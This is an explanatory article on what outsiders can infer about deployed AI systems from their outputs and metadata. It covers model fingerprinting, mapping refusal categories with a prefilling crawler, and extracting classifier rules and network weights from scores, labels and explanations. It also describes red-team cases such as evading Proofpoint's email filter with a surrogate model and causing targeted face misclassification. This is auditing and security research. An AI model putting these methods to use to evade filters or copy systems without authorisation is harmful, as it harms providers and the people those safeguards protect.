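# Inferring the decision logic, biases and model family of a deployed AI system from its responses and metadata

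## What does a deployed AI system show to an outsider?

A deployed AI system is a model together with its instructions, filters, routing and interface. The provider, the organisation that runs the system, usually keeps the model's weights and code private. Everyone else has black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and see outputs. Even so, outsiders can often work out a good deal about how the system makes decisions and which model it uses. In 2026, for example, the coding-tool company Cursor released a model named Composer 2 without disclosing which model it was built on. VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer named Fynn had passed the tool's traffic through a local proxy and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor confirmed the connection, and the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company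 Moonshot AI, as the base model that Cursor trained further.

That case was easy because the answer was in plain text. Most inference takes more work, and people want to infer different things. Take a bank's system for sorting loan applications. Its output ontology is the set of categories it can assign or act on: approve, decline, and perhaps "refer to a human", which applicants may never hear about. Its decision rule is the function that maps income, debts and other inputs to one of those categories. For a language model that recommends products, usually nobody can write down a rule, so it is more useful to measure decision tendencies, which are stable patterns in what the system chooses, such as the weight it gives to price. A bias is a systematic difference in treatment tied to a feature that should not matter, such as a surname, or a systematic error for one group.

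All of these are facts about behaviour, so an outsider with enough queries can in principle measure them directly. Model family is instead a fact about origin, since models belong to the same family if they share an architecture line, a tokenizer or a base model. A model's answers are only circumstantial evidence of its origin, so outsiders look for a fingerprint, a pattern in outputs or metadata that distinguishes one model from others. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes fingerprints, which come from a model's own characteristics, from watermarks, which developers usually add on purpose.

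### The layers between user and model

A user's message passes through several layers before a model produces anything, and the answer passes back through some of them:

1. The interface, which may be a web page, an app or an API (a connection through which programs send requests). It can reformat the answer or hide parts of it.
2. Filters, which block or rewrite some inputs and some outputs.
3. A router, which picks the model that will answer. A provider might send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one.
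4. The system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the provider or customer places before the user's message. Other added text often comes with it.
5. The model.
6. The sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each word.

Not every product has all six, but the added text can be long. Composer 2's prompt contains a system message, the format for calling tools, information about recent files and the user's past messages, all before the current task.

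A probe is an input that someone sends in order to learn about the system, with no interest in using the answer. It measures the whole stack. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, a method for identifying the language model behind an application, put this in one line:

$$o \sim s(LLM_v(q))$$

Here $q$ is the query, $o$ is the answer, $v$ is the unknown version of the model, and $\sim$ means that the system draws the answer at random from a distribution. The prompting configuration, $s$, comprises the sampling settings, the system prompt and any framework around the model, such as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. The outsider sees $q$ and $o$ and must infer $v$ without knowing $s$.

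When a chatbot refuses a question, the cause may be a filter that blocked the question before it reached the model, the system prompt, or the model's training, and a single refusal doesn't show which. To attribute a result to the model's weights, an outsider has to vary the other layers or hold them fixed, for instance by sending the same probes to the suspected model through its developer's API with no system prompt. Often this isn't necessary, such as when auditing lending, where the auditor should measure the output of the whole system because that is what affects applicants.

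The router is probably the easiest layer to forget. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) relayed a report that China's internet regulator was investigating whether those two companies had sent users' prompts to Claude, Anthropic's model. If a provider routed some of its traffic to another company's model, a batch of probes would return a mixture of the two models' behaviour, and the average would not accurately describe either one.

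### Tokens, logits and temperature

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A component called the tokenizer cuts the input into tokens and turns the model's output tokens back into text. Tokenizers differ between model families, so the same sentence may come to 20 tokens in one model and 23 in another.

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

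$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a sampling setting. The system then draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

If only three tokens are possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature $T=1$ are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of the most likely token rises to 0.87 at $T=0.5$ and falls to 0.51 at $T=2$. As the temperature approaches zero, the system picks that token nearly every time. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights, so two products with the same model can differ visibly in how much their answers vary.

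A log probability is the logarithm of one of these probabilities. In the example at $T=1$, the log probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between them equal the gaps between the logits, and only a constant common to all three is lost, so log probabilities are nearly as useful to an outsider as the logits.

Log probabilities also save many queries. An outsider who sees only text has to estimate the second token's probability of 0.24 by repeating the same question and counting how often the token appears. This takes roughly 1,850 queries for a standard error of 0.01, whereas one response with log probabilities gives the figure directly. The saving matters because users pay for every API call and so have to trade accuracy against money, as *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) notes.

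### The ladder of access

How much an outsider can learn depends heavily on what arrives with the answer. Apart from its content, everything that arrives counts as metadata.

| What comes back | Example | What an outsider gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | "declined" | Which side of a boundary this input falls on |
| Label with score | "declined, 0.62" | Distance from the boundary, so that small changes to the input show up |
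| Log probabilities | The five likeliest next tokens, with values | The distribution behind the answer, without repeated sampling |
| Token counts | 412 in, 96 out | How the tokenizer cuts known text, and sometimes the length of hidden text |
| Timing | 840 milliseconds | Hints about model size, routing and hidden work |
| Identifiers | Model name, version, request number | Sometimes the answer itself |

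Each of the first three rungs of the ladder gives a finer view of the same decision, but token counts, timing and identifiers can accompany any of them. A service that returns a bare label may still send a processing time with it. OpenAI documents response headers (lines of data sent ahead of the answer) that give the organisation behind the request, the processing time in milliseconds, the API version, a unique request identifier and rate limits. Pasquini and colleagues assume for their analysis that only the text of the answer leaks. Real endpoints, the network addresses at which a provider serves a named model, often reveal more.

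*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) illustrates what an auditor gains by moving from labels to scores. An auditor who sees only yes-or-no decisions has to compare how often each group gets a yes. With scores, the auditor can compare the groups' averages, which also reflect how narrowly each person passed or failed. The paper calls this a proxy audit, which is accurate because a gap in average scores need not produce an equal gap in decisions. For example, two groups can have different average scores even if everyone in both clears the threshold and gets a yes.

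Providers that return log probabilities usually do so only for the highest-ranked tokens. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares a model before and after further training, points out that if only the top five are returned, the two models' lists may have few or no tokens in common, which leaves little to compare.

The usual names for levels of access are less helpful than they seem because papers define them differently. *Sequential Fairness Auditing* notes that people sometimes call access to logits "white-box", although it requires no access to the model's parameters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts logits and log probabilities as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to a deployment's server logs, system prompts, document stores and records of tool calls, but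 not the weights. It is safer to ask exactly what the system returns. Log probabilities that any paying customer can request are part of the output, and using them requires no access to weights or code.

### Probing and watching

In some methods, which are called active, the outsider writes special inputs and studies the responses. LLMmap works this way and is named after Nmap, a tool that maps computer networks by sending probes. Passive methods use only material that the system produces anyway. Pasquini and colleagues cite earlier work that told model families apart by the vocabulary and grammar of their text. Fynn's discovery was also close to passive, since the proxy recorded requests that the tool would have sent anyway. Active probing lets the outsider choose the most informative inputs, but it costs money and leaves traces in the provider's logs. Passive observation leaves few traces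 or none, but it limits the outsider to what the system happens to produce.

Reading what a system exposes and sending it inputs work well together. MITRE (2026) documents a 2019 exercise in which researchers at the firm Silent Break Security noticed, just by reading message headers, that ProofPoint's email filter left its model's scores there. They then sent many emails through the filter to collect scores, trained a surrogate model (a copy that imitates the original) on them, and used it to find words that raised or lowered a message's score. This let them write malicious emails that got past the real filter.

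Closed-set identification chooses from a fixed list of known models, while open-set identification also allows the answer "none of these". For models on its list, LLMmap's closed-set classifier picks the right version out of 42 with over 95% accuracy after as few as eight queries. A closed-set method gives an unlisted model the name of a listed one, and the result looks the same as a correct identification. The open-set version of LLMmap turns a system's answers into a numerical signature and compares it with a database, to which users can add new models.

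### Who does this, and why

Identifying the model version saves attackers effort later, because they can prepare inputs that work against that version in particular. Pasquini and colleagues point out that if the model is open, the attacker can download a copy and attack it with full access. If it is proprietary, the attacker can practise on the developer's own API and avoid the target application's rate limits and monitoring.

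Auditors want to know whether a system is safe or fair, but those outside the company seldom get much access to it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that external researchers often have only black-box access, while internal teams may see everything. It adds that competition has made companies more secretive, which makes black-box methods more valuable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for at least black-box access, preferably with control over settings such as temperature, which lets an auditor hold one layer of the stack constant. In practice, the paper says, developers still decide how much access to give.

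Customers want to know whether a service is running the model they are paying for. They cannot look inside a commercial service, so they can check this themselves only by querying it. Model owners similarly want to know whether someone else's product is derived from their model. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which black-box methods for tracing descent performed much worse than methods that use a model's internals.

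Competitors may be more interested in copying a system than in understanding it. Training a model on another's outputs is called distillation, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covers allegations that the two Chinese companies distilled OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Investigators arrive after something has gone wrong. *AI Forensics* gives the external regulator or incident-response team as its standard example of a black-box investigator, who needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to go beyond black-box access. A company that deploys someone else's model is better placed because it can examine its own logs and prompts.

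### The security vocabulary

Security specialists have standard names for several of these inferences. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The 2026.07 edition of the ATLAS data contains three relevant entries.

Discover AI Model Ontology (AML.T0013) is a MITRE technique for finding out what a model can output, such as the types of object it can detect. An adversary may query the model repeatedly to draw out its categories, or find them in a configuration file or the documentation. MITRE lists the technique for predictive AI only, which seems narrow, because a language model that sorts support tickets also has a fixed set of categories. In the accompanying case, MITRE's red team, which attacks systems to test them, queried a commercial face identification service to learn which people it could identify.

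Discover AI Model Family (AML.T0014) covers learning a model's general family from documentation or from its responses to carefully constructed examples. Discover AI Model Outputs (AML.T0063) covers finding outputs, such as class scores, that the system does not need to function and that the provider did not intend users to see. The ProofPoint headers are an example of such outputs. MITRE lists both techniques for predictive, generative and agentic AI.

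Each entry also has a maturity rating, which grades the evidence that the technique has been used. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system, and "Realized" means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The ontology and outputs entries are rated "Demonstrated", and the model family entry is rated "Feasible".

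The published work on identifying models mostly supports that lower rating, though LLMmap is a borderline case. Pasquini and colleagues deliberately avoided other people's applications and ran every attack in simulated environments on their own premises, which is clearly a research setting. But they tested proprietary models as well as open ones, behind unknown system prompts, random sampling and RAG. If that is realistic enough to count as a demonstration, the entry belongs one level higher. Composer 2 does not settle the question, because Fynn read an identifier and did not have to infer the model from its answers. MITRE may revisit the rating soon, since it has moved ATLAS to monthly releases (MITRE, 2026).

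## How can an outsider find out which categories a system uses?

To work out how a system decides, an outsider first needs to know its output ontology, the set of categories it can assign. They can read the list in documentation or a configuration file, or send varied inputs and record the labels returned until no new ones appear.

### Reading the list

When a system's list of categories is public, reading it is much easier than inferring the categories from responses. OpenAI documents 13 categories for its moderation endpoint, which scores text and images for harmful content. They fall under six headings (harassment, hate, illicit, self-harm, sexual and violence), each with at least one subcategory, such as "violence/graphic".

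The documentation also defines some boundaries that would be hard to guess. The hate category covers only abuse based on certain characteristics, such as race, religion and disability, so abuse aimed at chess players counts as harassment instead. Someone without the documentation could find this boundary by sending the same insult with different targets, but only if they thought to try a group like chess players.

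Rekognition, an Amazon image analysis service, arranges its moderation labels in a tree. According to Amazon's *API ModerationLabel*, each label has fields for its parent's name and its level in the tree, from 1 to 3, so even one response can show part of the structure.

Published category lists go out of date. AWS (2024) added 26 moderation labels in a single update and moved from two tiers to three. *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* advises video customers on version 6.1 to review the updated labels and scores, since version 7 introduced some categories and modified others. It is therefore worth sending some probes even when a list is available, and recording the date and model version.

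### Finding labels by sending inputs

Suppose that a system has 100 labels and that a random input is equally likely to trigger any of them. Once $k$ labels have turned up, the chance that the next query produces a new one is $(100-k)/100$, so the average wait for it is $100/(100-k)$ queries. Adding up all the waits gives

$$\frac{100}{100}+\frac{100}{99}+\cdots+\frac{100}{2}+\frac{100}{1}\approx 519$$

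Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after a shopper who wants one of every coupon hidden in cereal boxes. On average, the last ten labels take more queries (about 293) than the first 90 (about 226). The total varies a lot between searches, with a standard deviation of about 126 queries.

An outsider limited to a fixed number of queries can estimate how many labels those queries will miss. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the expected number of labels still unseen after $n$ queries as $K(1-1/K)^n$, where $K$ is the number of equally likely labels. With 100 labels and 300 queries, about five labels would be expected to remain unseen.

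Real labels are rarely equally likely. If the system assigns a label to one in 1,000 inputs, the chance of missing it in $n$ queries is $0.999^n$, so an outsider needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it. For any rare label, the number of queries needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the label's probability.

These calculations assume that the outsider already knows how many labels there are or how rare they are, which is usually what they want to find out. The Good-Turing estimate needs neither. Alan Turing developed it while working on the Enigma code, and it estimates the probability that the next query will produce a label nobody has seen yet:

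$$\text{unseen probability}\approx\frac{N_1}{n}$$

Here $N_1$ is the number of labels seen exactly once. If 12 labels have appeared once in 500 queries, the labels not yet seen have a combined probability of about 2.4%. If a randomly chosen one of the 500 queries had come last, the chance that its label would have been new is 12 in 500, because 12 of the queries returned a label that appears nowhere else. The next query should have about the same chance of returning a new label.

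The estimate is rough at this sample size. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, compare several ways to put an error on it. One of them also uses $N_2$, the number of labels seen exactly twice, and gives this 95% interval:

$$\frac{N_1}{n}\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{N_1+2N_2}}{n}$$

If eight labels have appeared twice, the interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.5%. When every label has appeared at least three times, the formula gives exactly zero with no margin of error, which would wrongly suggest that the list is complete. For small counts, Chang and colleagues switch to an interval based on the Poisson distribution. If every label has appeared at least three times in 500 queries, the upper end of that interval is still about 0.7%.

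Good-Turing estimates the combined probability of the missing labels but not their number. A combined probability of 2.4% could come from 24 labels that each appear once in 1,000 inputs, or 240 that each appear once in 10,000. *The Statistical Compass* treats the count as a separate question and gives the example of an analysis of Shakespeare's vocabulary, which found the data consistent with at least 35,000 words beyond those observed.

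A bigger problem is that the estimate applies only to the kind of input the outsider has sent. Someone who sends 500 holiday photos to a service that can also label X-rays may get a reassuring estimate without ever seeing a medical label. Another 500 holiday photos would probably reveal fewer new labels than 20 pictures of something else.

### What the losing labels add

A service that returns a score for every category reveals the whole list in one query, while one that returns only the winning label reveals at most one new category per query. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns a score for each of its 13 categories, whether or not the content triggered it. Amazon's Rekognition returns only labels with at least 50% confidence unless the caller sets a different minimum, which hides most of the losing labels by default. Providers can also expose losing scores by accident, as Proofpoint did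 in its email headers.

Even a partial list of labels in each answer reduces the number of queries needed. If each answer contained five labels drawn with equal probability from 100, about 100 queries would be enough instead of 519. The saving is smaller in practice because the lower-ranked labels tend to resemble the top one, so the same labels often appear together.

That same tendency shows which categories are close together. Suppose an image service scores a photo at 0.55 for "husky", 0.40 for "wolf" and almost nothing for "teapot". Over many photos, an outsider can record which labels come second to which, and group those that often appear together. This takes longer if the service returns only its top label, because the outsider has to crop or blur each photo and note which label replaces the first. Labels can also be close for reasons unrelated to their meaning. If "wolf" came second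 for every dog photographed in snow, the system would probably be relying on the background.

This works best when each text can have only one label. Under OpenAI's scheme, several categories can apply to the same text, so high scores for both "harassment" and "harassment/threatening" may simply mean that the text contains a threat.

### A list of faces

In a face identification service, the labels are people, so the output ontology is a list of identities. MITRE's red team queried a commercial service for its list in an exercise dated 2020. The team wanted to make the service report one particular wrong identity, which is called a targeted misclassification.

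MITRE records the exercise as ten steps. The team did background research, gained access through a valid account and reached the service's API. In the fourth step, it queried that API to identify the list of people. It then gathered public data, built a surrogate model and used the model to design a visual pattern. The team printed the pattern and placed it in the physical environment, where it caused the misclassifications the team wanted.

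The fourth step was a small part of the work, but the goal depended on it, because a service can only mistake someone for a person on its list. Learning who is on the list could itself be harmful, for example if it is a watchlist. The exercise shows that enumeration can work on a commercial product, but not how much effort it takes, because MITRE gives neither the number of queries nor the number of identities.

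### Categories behind open-ended answers

A language model can write almost any text, so the useful categories to look for are those that change how the system handles a request. The system refuses some requests, a router may send others to a different model, and a filter may flag others for moderation. Providers may publish some of these categories, but an outsider usually has to find the rest by probing.

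Refusals are the easiest of these classes to recognize, and some models word them so consistently that the wording almost serves as a label. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons, which makes refusals harder to count automatically, but the reasons may provide clues to the category behind each one.

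However, the stated reason can be wrong. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) had models repeat texts on social issues and measured the share refused for each topic. GPT-5 signalled refusals with error codes, whereas GPT-4.1 used only ordinary sentences. In the first round, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals cited length. When the researchers shortened the requests, some went through, but the model refused others again, still citing length.

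A fixed set of test questions can only find refusals that somebody thought to test for. Rager, Wendler and colleagues therefore built a crawler, described in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). It writes the beginning of the model's answer so that the model continues with a list of sensitive subjects, then uses those subjects to find more. Because starting the answer can influence what the model lists, the crawler checks each subject separately with ordinary requests.

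The main test used Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose public training data include 36 topics it is trained to refuse. With a budget of 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 30 of them according to the paper's results table, or 31 according to its abstract. Asking the model directly for its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts, so the crawler added little there. It was much more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where it found refusals on subjects such as Taiwan and the Chinese political system that asking directly had missed.

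Some categories concerned the form of a request and had little to do with its subject. Asking "What do you think of [topic]?" detected refusals about fraud but missed the model's refusals of incomplete requests and of questions about its personal preferences. Rager and colleagues found these only after testing each subject with fuller, more realistic requests.

They also found that the classes can change by accident. Perplexity, an AI search company, had retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove political censorship. A compressed 8-bit version refused ten clusters of topics, while the uncompressed version refused none. Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed version but served the compressed one to customers, and had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. An outsider who wants to know what customers get should therefore probe the endpoint customers use, even if the weights are public.

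The crawler needs an API that lets callers write the beginning of the model's answer, and most popular APIs did not allow this in 2025. The crawler also can't show whether the developer intended a refusal or the model generalised from something else in its training.

Failed requests can also point to a hidden category. In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), 95 of 37,500 queries still failed after up to five retries. About 70% of these errors concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and all of those came from two models from the developer Mistral. Random network faults are unlikely to cluster like that, so some kind of topic filter seems more likely. The errors alone don't show whether the filter was part of the models or screened requests before they reached them.

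None of these methods catches a topic that a system answers in a slanted way. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) excludes such "soft censorship", including selective omission and historical revisionism, because it does not show up as refusal. Routing is also hard to see, since an answer may look normal whichever model wrote it. A list of refused topics may therefore omit many others that the system treats differently.

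### What missing and crude categories tell an auditor

If a category is missing, an auditor knows that the system cannot report that kind of content, however accurate it is otherwise. None of the 13 categories in OpenAI's moderation endpoint covers misinformation or the exposure of personal data, so a company that relies on the endpoint needs another way to catch them.

Seven of the endpoint's 13 categories, including hate and harassment, work only on text. If a customer sends an image alone, the endpoint returns a score of 0 for these categories without checking them. An auditor could therefore wrongly conclude that the endpoint had checked a racist cartoon and found no hate. The response includes a field that lists the input types used for each score, so an auditor can see whether the endpoint checked the image for that category.

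A system with crude categories treats unlike cases the same way. OpenAI's "illicit" label covers advice on committing illicit acts in general, so a website could not use it to block instructions for money laundering while allowing tips on sneaking into a cinema. If a lender's system has only "approve" and "decline", every borderline applicant gets one or the other, and those decisions are a good place for an auditor to look for errors first. The model may still make finer distinctions than its output shows, since a provider may merge labels to reveal less.

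A system may list a category but detect it poorly. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports accuracy on text for each category as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The moderation model scores 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. An auditor who cares about threats should test that category with many examples before relying on it.

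## How can the rule behind a classifier's decisions be reconstructed?

Once an outsider knows which categories a system uses, they can look for the rule that sorts inputs into them. If the rule is simple and the system returns scores, the outsider can calculate it exactly from a few answers.

### Solving for the weights

Take a lender that scores applicants on two features, income ($x_1$) and debt ($x_2$), both on a rescaled range. Suppose it uses logistic regression, a simple and very common type of classifier. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant (the intercept, $b$), and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

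$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2)}}$$

The lender approves anyone who scores above 0.5. The outsider doesn't know $b$, $w_1$ or $w_2$, but can undo the squeezing, because $\ln(p/(1-p))$ gives back the total. Three probes are enough:

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Score | $\ln(p/(1-p))$ | Equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | $b=-1$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | $b+w_1=1$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | $b+w_2=-2$ |

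The intercept is therefore −1, and the weights are 2 for income and −1 for debt. The outsider can now calculate any applicant's score without asking the lender. They can check the result with a fourth probe, (1, 1), which should score exactly 0.5. Any other score would mean that the lender's rule is not a logistic regression on these two features.

With $d$ features, the unknowns are the $d$ weights and one intercept, $d+1$ in total. Each score gives one linear equation, so $d+1$ probes are necessary, and they are sufficient if their equations are independent. The probes (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) give three equations but don't determine the weight on debt, because debt is 0 in all three.

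In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed logistic regression models that they had trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries per model on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices at the time, a copy cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so a larger training dataset doesn't make a model more expensive to copy.

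The same idea works on small neural networks, although the equations are no longer linear and the attacker has to solve them approximately. For a network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries were enough to build a copy that matched the original on 99.96% of test cases.

Decision trees need a different method because their scores don't change smoothly with the input. A tree applies a series of tests (such as "is income above 40?") that lead to one of a fixed number of leaves, each with its own label and confidence value. Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence value to identify the leaf. They found the thresholds by changing one feature at a time and noting where the confidence value changed. On BigML, a commercial prediction service, they copied a tree with 26 leaves exactly in 1,150 queries. BigML also accepted inputs with features left blank, which let them work down from the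 top of the tree. Without this, they would have needed 1,722 queries.

All of these attacks assume that the outsider knows the model's type. When Amazon's documentation left details out, Tramèr and colleagues guessed them, attempted the extraction, and checked whether the copy matched. A wrong guess produces a poor copy, so extraction can also test guesses about how a provider prepares its inputs.

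### When only labels come back

Suppose the lender now returns only "approve" or "decline". The outsider can no longer write down equations but can still look for the boundary between the two answers. In 2005, Lowd and Meek published a method for doing this with linear classifiers.

With debt fixed at 0.4, an applicant with income 0 gets "decline" and one with income 1 gets "approve", so the boundary lies between them. The outsider tries the midpoint, 0.5 ("decline"), then 0.75 ("approve"), 0.625 ("decline") and 0.6875 ("decline"), closing in on 0.7. Each query halves the gap, so ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth and twenty to within a millionth. A second search with debt fixed at 0.8 finds the boundary at income 0.9. Two points determine a line, and the line through these two is $2x_1-x_2=1$, the same boundary as before.

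Labels reveal the ratios between the weights but not their size. Weights of 20 and −10 with an intercept of −10 would produce the same labels as weights and an intercept one-tenth the size, although their scores would rise far more steeply near the boundary. This hardly matters for predicting decisions, but it leaves an outsider unable to tell how confident the model was.

Reconstructing the rule without scores also takes more queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to run Lowd and Meek's attack, 50 times as many as with scores. They did better with adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a rough copy of the target, queries the target on the inputs where the copy is least certain, and retrains the copy. This method took 827 queries on average to match the target on over 99% of inputs. It also worked when the service itself converted categories into numbers,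 which defeats Lowd and Meek's line searches.

### Networks built from linear pieces

Many neural networks are built from ReLU neurons, which makes them easier to reconstruct than one would expect from boundaries that can take almost any shape. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function of its input. The network's function therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which one neuron's total is exactly zero. In the first layer, the direction of the crease reveals that neuron's weights.

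An outsider who sees precise scores can find a crease by moving in a straight line and watching for a sudden change in slope. With labels alone there is no slope to watch. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, showed that the shape of the decision boundary is enough, because the boundary bends wherever it crosses a crease. In outline, the attack goes as follows:

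1. Bisect between two inputs with different labels to find a point on the boundary.
2. Follow the boundary until it bends, which means that some neuron has switched.
3. Collect many bends and group those that come from the same neuron. Together they reveal the neuron's weights, up to a common multiple.
4. Work out on which side of the crease the neuron is active.
5. Treat that layer as known and repeat for the next one.

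The fourth step had been the main obstacle. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) described an attack that in theory recovers an equivalent network from labels, but it had to guess the active side for every neuron at once, and each extra neuron doubles the number of combinations. Carlini and colleagues instead move away from the crease in both directions along the boundary. The next bend caused by a later layer tends to come sooner on the active side, because the neuron affects later layers only on that side. The tendency is weak at any one point, so they take a vote over hundreds of points.

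They recovered all 935,370 of their target's parameters, but this was a proof of concept that an outsider could not have run. Their code computed the tilt of the boundary from inside the model, left out the time needed to group the bends, and assumed that the earlier layers had been recovered perfectly. The theory also had a gap. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points out that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, because its crease is hard to find, and that the search gets exponentially harder with depth.

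Two papers from 2026 get closer to a real attack. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster way to group the bends, which took about a minute for 2,000 of them, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the earlier method. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) finds each neuron's active side by reusing the bends already collected, so this step needs no queries of its own. On a network with five hidden layers, using 50 bends per neuron, this method got 506 of 510 neurons right, compared with 337 for the walking method. Ito, Miura and Todo then carried out every step from outside on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing.

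| Attack | Target network | Label queries | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Four hidden layers, 832 neurons | No outside count | All weights, with inside help |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | LeNet-5, a small image network | 2.1 billion | The convolutional layers only |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Four hidden layers of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion | All but (almost) inactive neurons; 98.5% to 100% agreement |
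| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Six hidden layers of 16 neurons | 106 billion | All but (almost) inactive neurons; 99.7% to 99.9% agreement |

The smaller of the two networks that Ito and colleagues copied has about 13,500 parameters, so the attack used roughly 390,000 queries per parameter. At the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon charged in 2016, the queries would cost about $530,000, for a network that a laptop can train in minutes. The attacker must also know the network's layout and be able to send inputs of any value at very high precision. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would not allow such inputs. The agreement figures were measured on random noise, not on pictures of digits or clothes.

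Labels alone are enough to recover a network's weights. This is still a remote threat to commercial systems, and most outsiders don't need to recover the weights.

### Imitation instead of recovery

The cheaper option is to train a surrogate model on the target's answers. The surrogate need not have the same structure as the target, as long as it gives the same answers. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs in some reference set $D$ on which the surrogate $\hat m$ agrees with the target $m$:

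$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{number of inputs in } D \text{ with } \hat m(x)=m(x)}{\text{number of inputs in } D}$$

Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of inputs on which a model gives the correct answer. Suppose a lender's system wrongly declines 10 of every 100 applicants and judges the rest correctly. A copy that repeats all 10 mistakes has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while one that corrects them has 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy. The second copy would make better lending decisions, but it is useless to an auditor who wants to study the mistakes.

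Accuracy and fidelity can rank methods differently. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2026) copied an income classifier trained on 2018 data from California and tested the copies on 2014 data from Michigan. The most accurate method was clearly behind on fidelity.

A fidelity figure also depends heavily on the inputs used to measure it. When Tramèr and colleagues copied a spam filter's decision tree using only complete inputs, the copy agreed with the original on 100% of random inputs but only 87% of real test emails. The random inputs apparently missed branches that real emails use. Realistic inputs can also overstate a copy's fidelity, because most of them lie far from the decision boundary, where agreement is easy. Zhao and colleagues therefore report fidelity separately for cases near the threshold. For a lender, these are the borderline applicants, who are most worth checking.

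### How explanations speed up copying

Some loan systems give rejected applicants a counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change that would have led to approval. This explanation is useful to the applicant, but also to anyone trying to copy the system.

The lender from the earlier example, with weights of 2 on income and −1 on debt, declines an applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.6 and advises that income of 0.7 and debt of 0.4 would have been enough. The suggested point lies on the boundary, so the outsider doesn't need a bisection search to find one. The suggested change raises income by 0.4 and lowers debt by 0.2, a ratio of 2 to −1, which is also the ratio of the weights. This one explanation therefore reveals the whole boundary, because a point on it and the ratio of the weights are enough to determine it.

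*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) proves that the line from an input to its closest counterfactual always meets a smooth boundary at a right angle. If the boundary is curved, each explanation gives one flat approximation to it, and the copy improves as these accumulate. For a smooth, convex approval region, the paper shows that the expected error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/(d-1)}$, where $n$ is the number of explanations and $d$ the number of features. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many explanations with three features and 32 times as many with 11, so explanations help less with rules with many features than the two-feature example suggests.

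A decision tree's rule can be reconstructed exactly. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025), the attacker starts at the centre of the input space and asks the service for the nearest input that gets a different answer, called a counterfactual. The feature that changed, and its new value, reveal one of the tree's thresholds. The attacker splits the space there and repeats the process in each part until a part contains no counterfactual, which proves that every input in it gets the same answer. The guarantee of an exact copy rests on the strong assumption that the service always returns the true nearest counterfactual, even within a region the attacker chooses. The number of regions can also become very large, since a tree with nine thresholds on each of three features can divide the space into 1,000 boxes.

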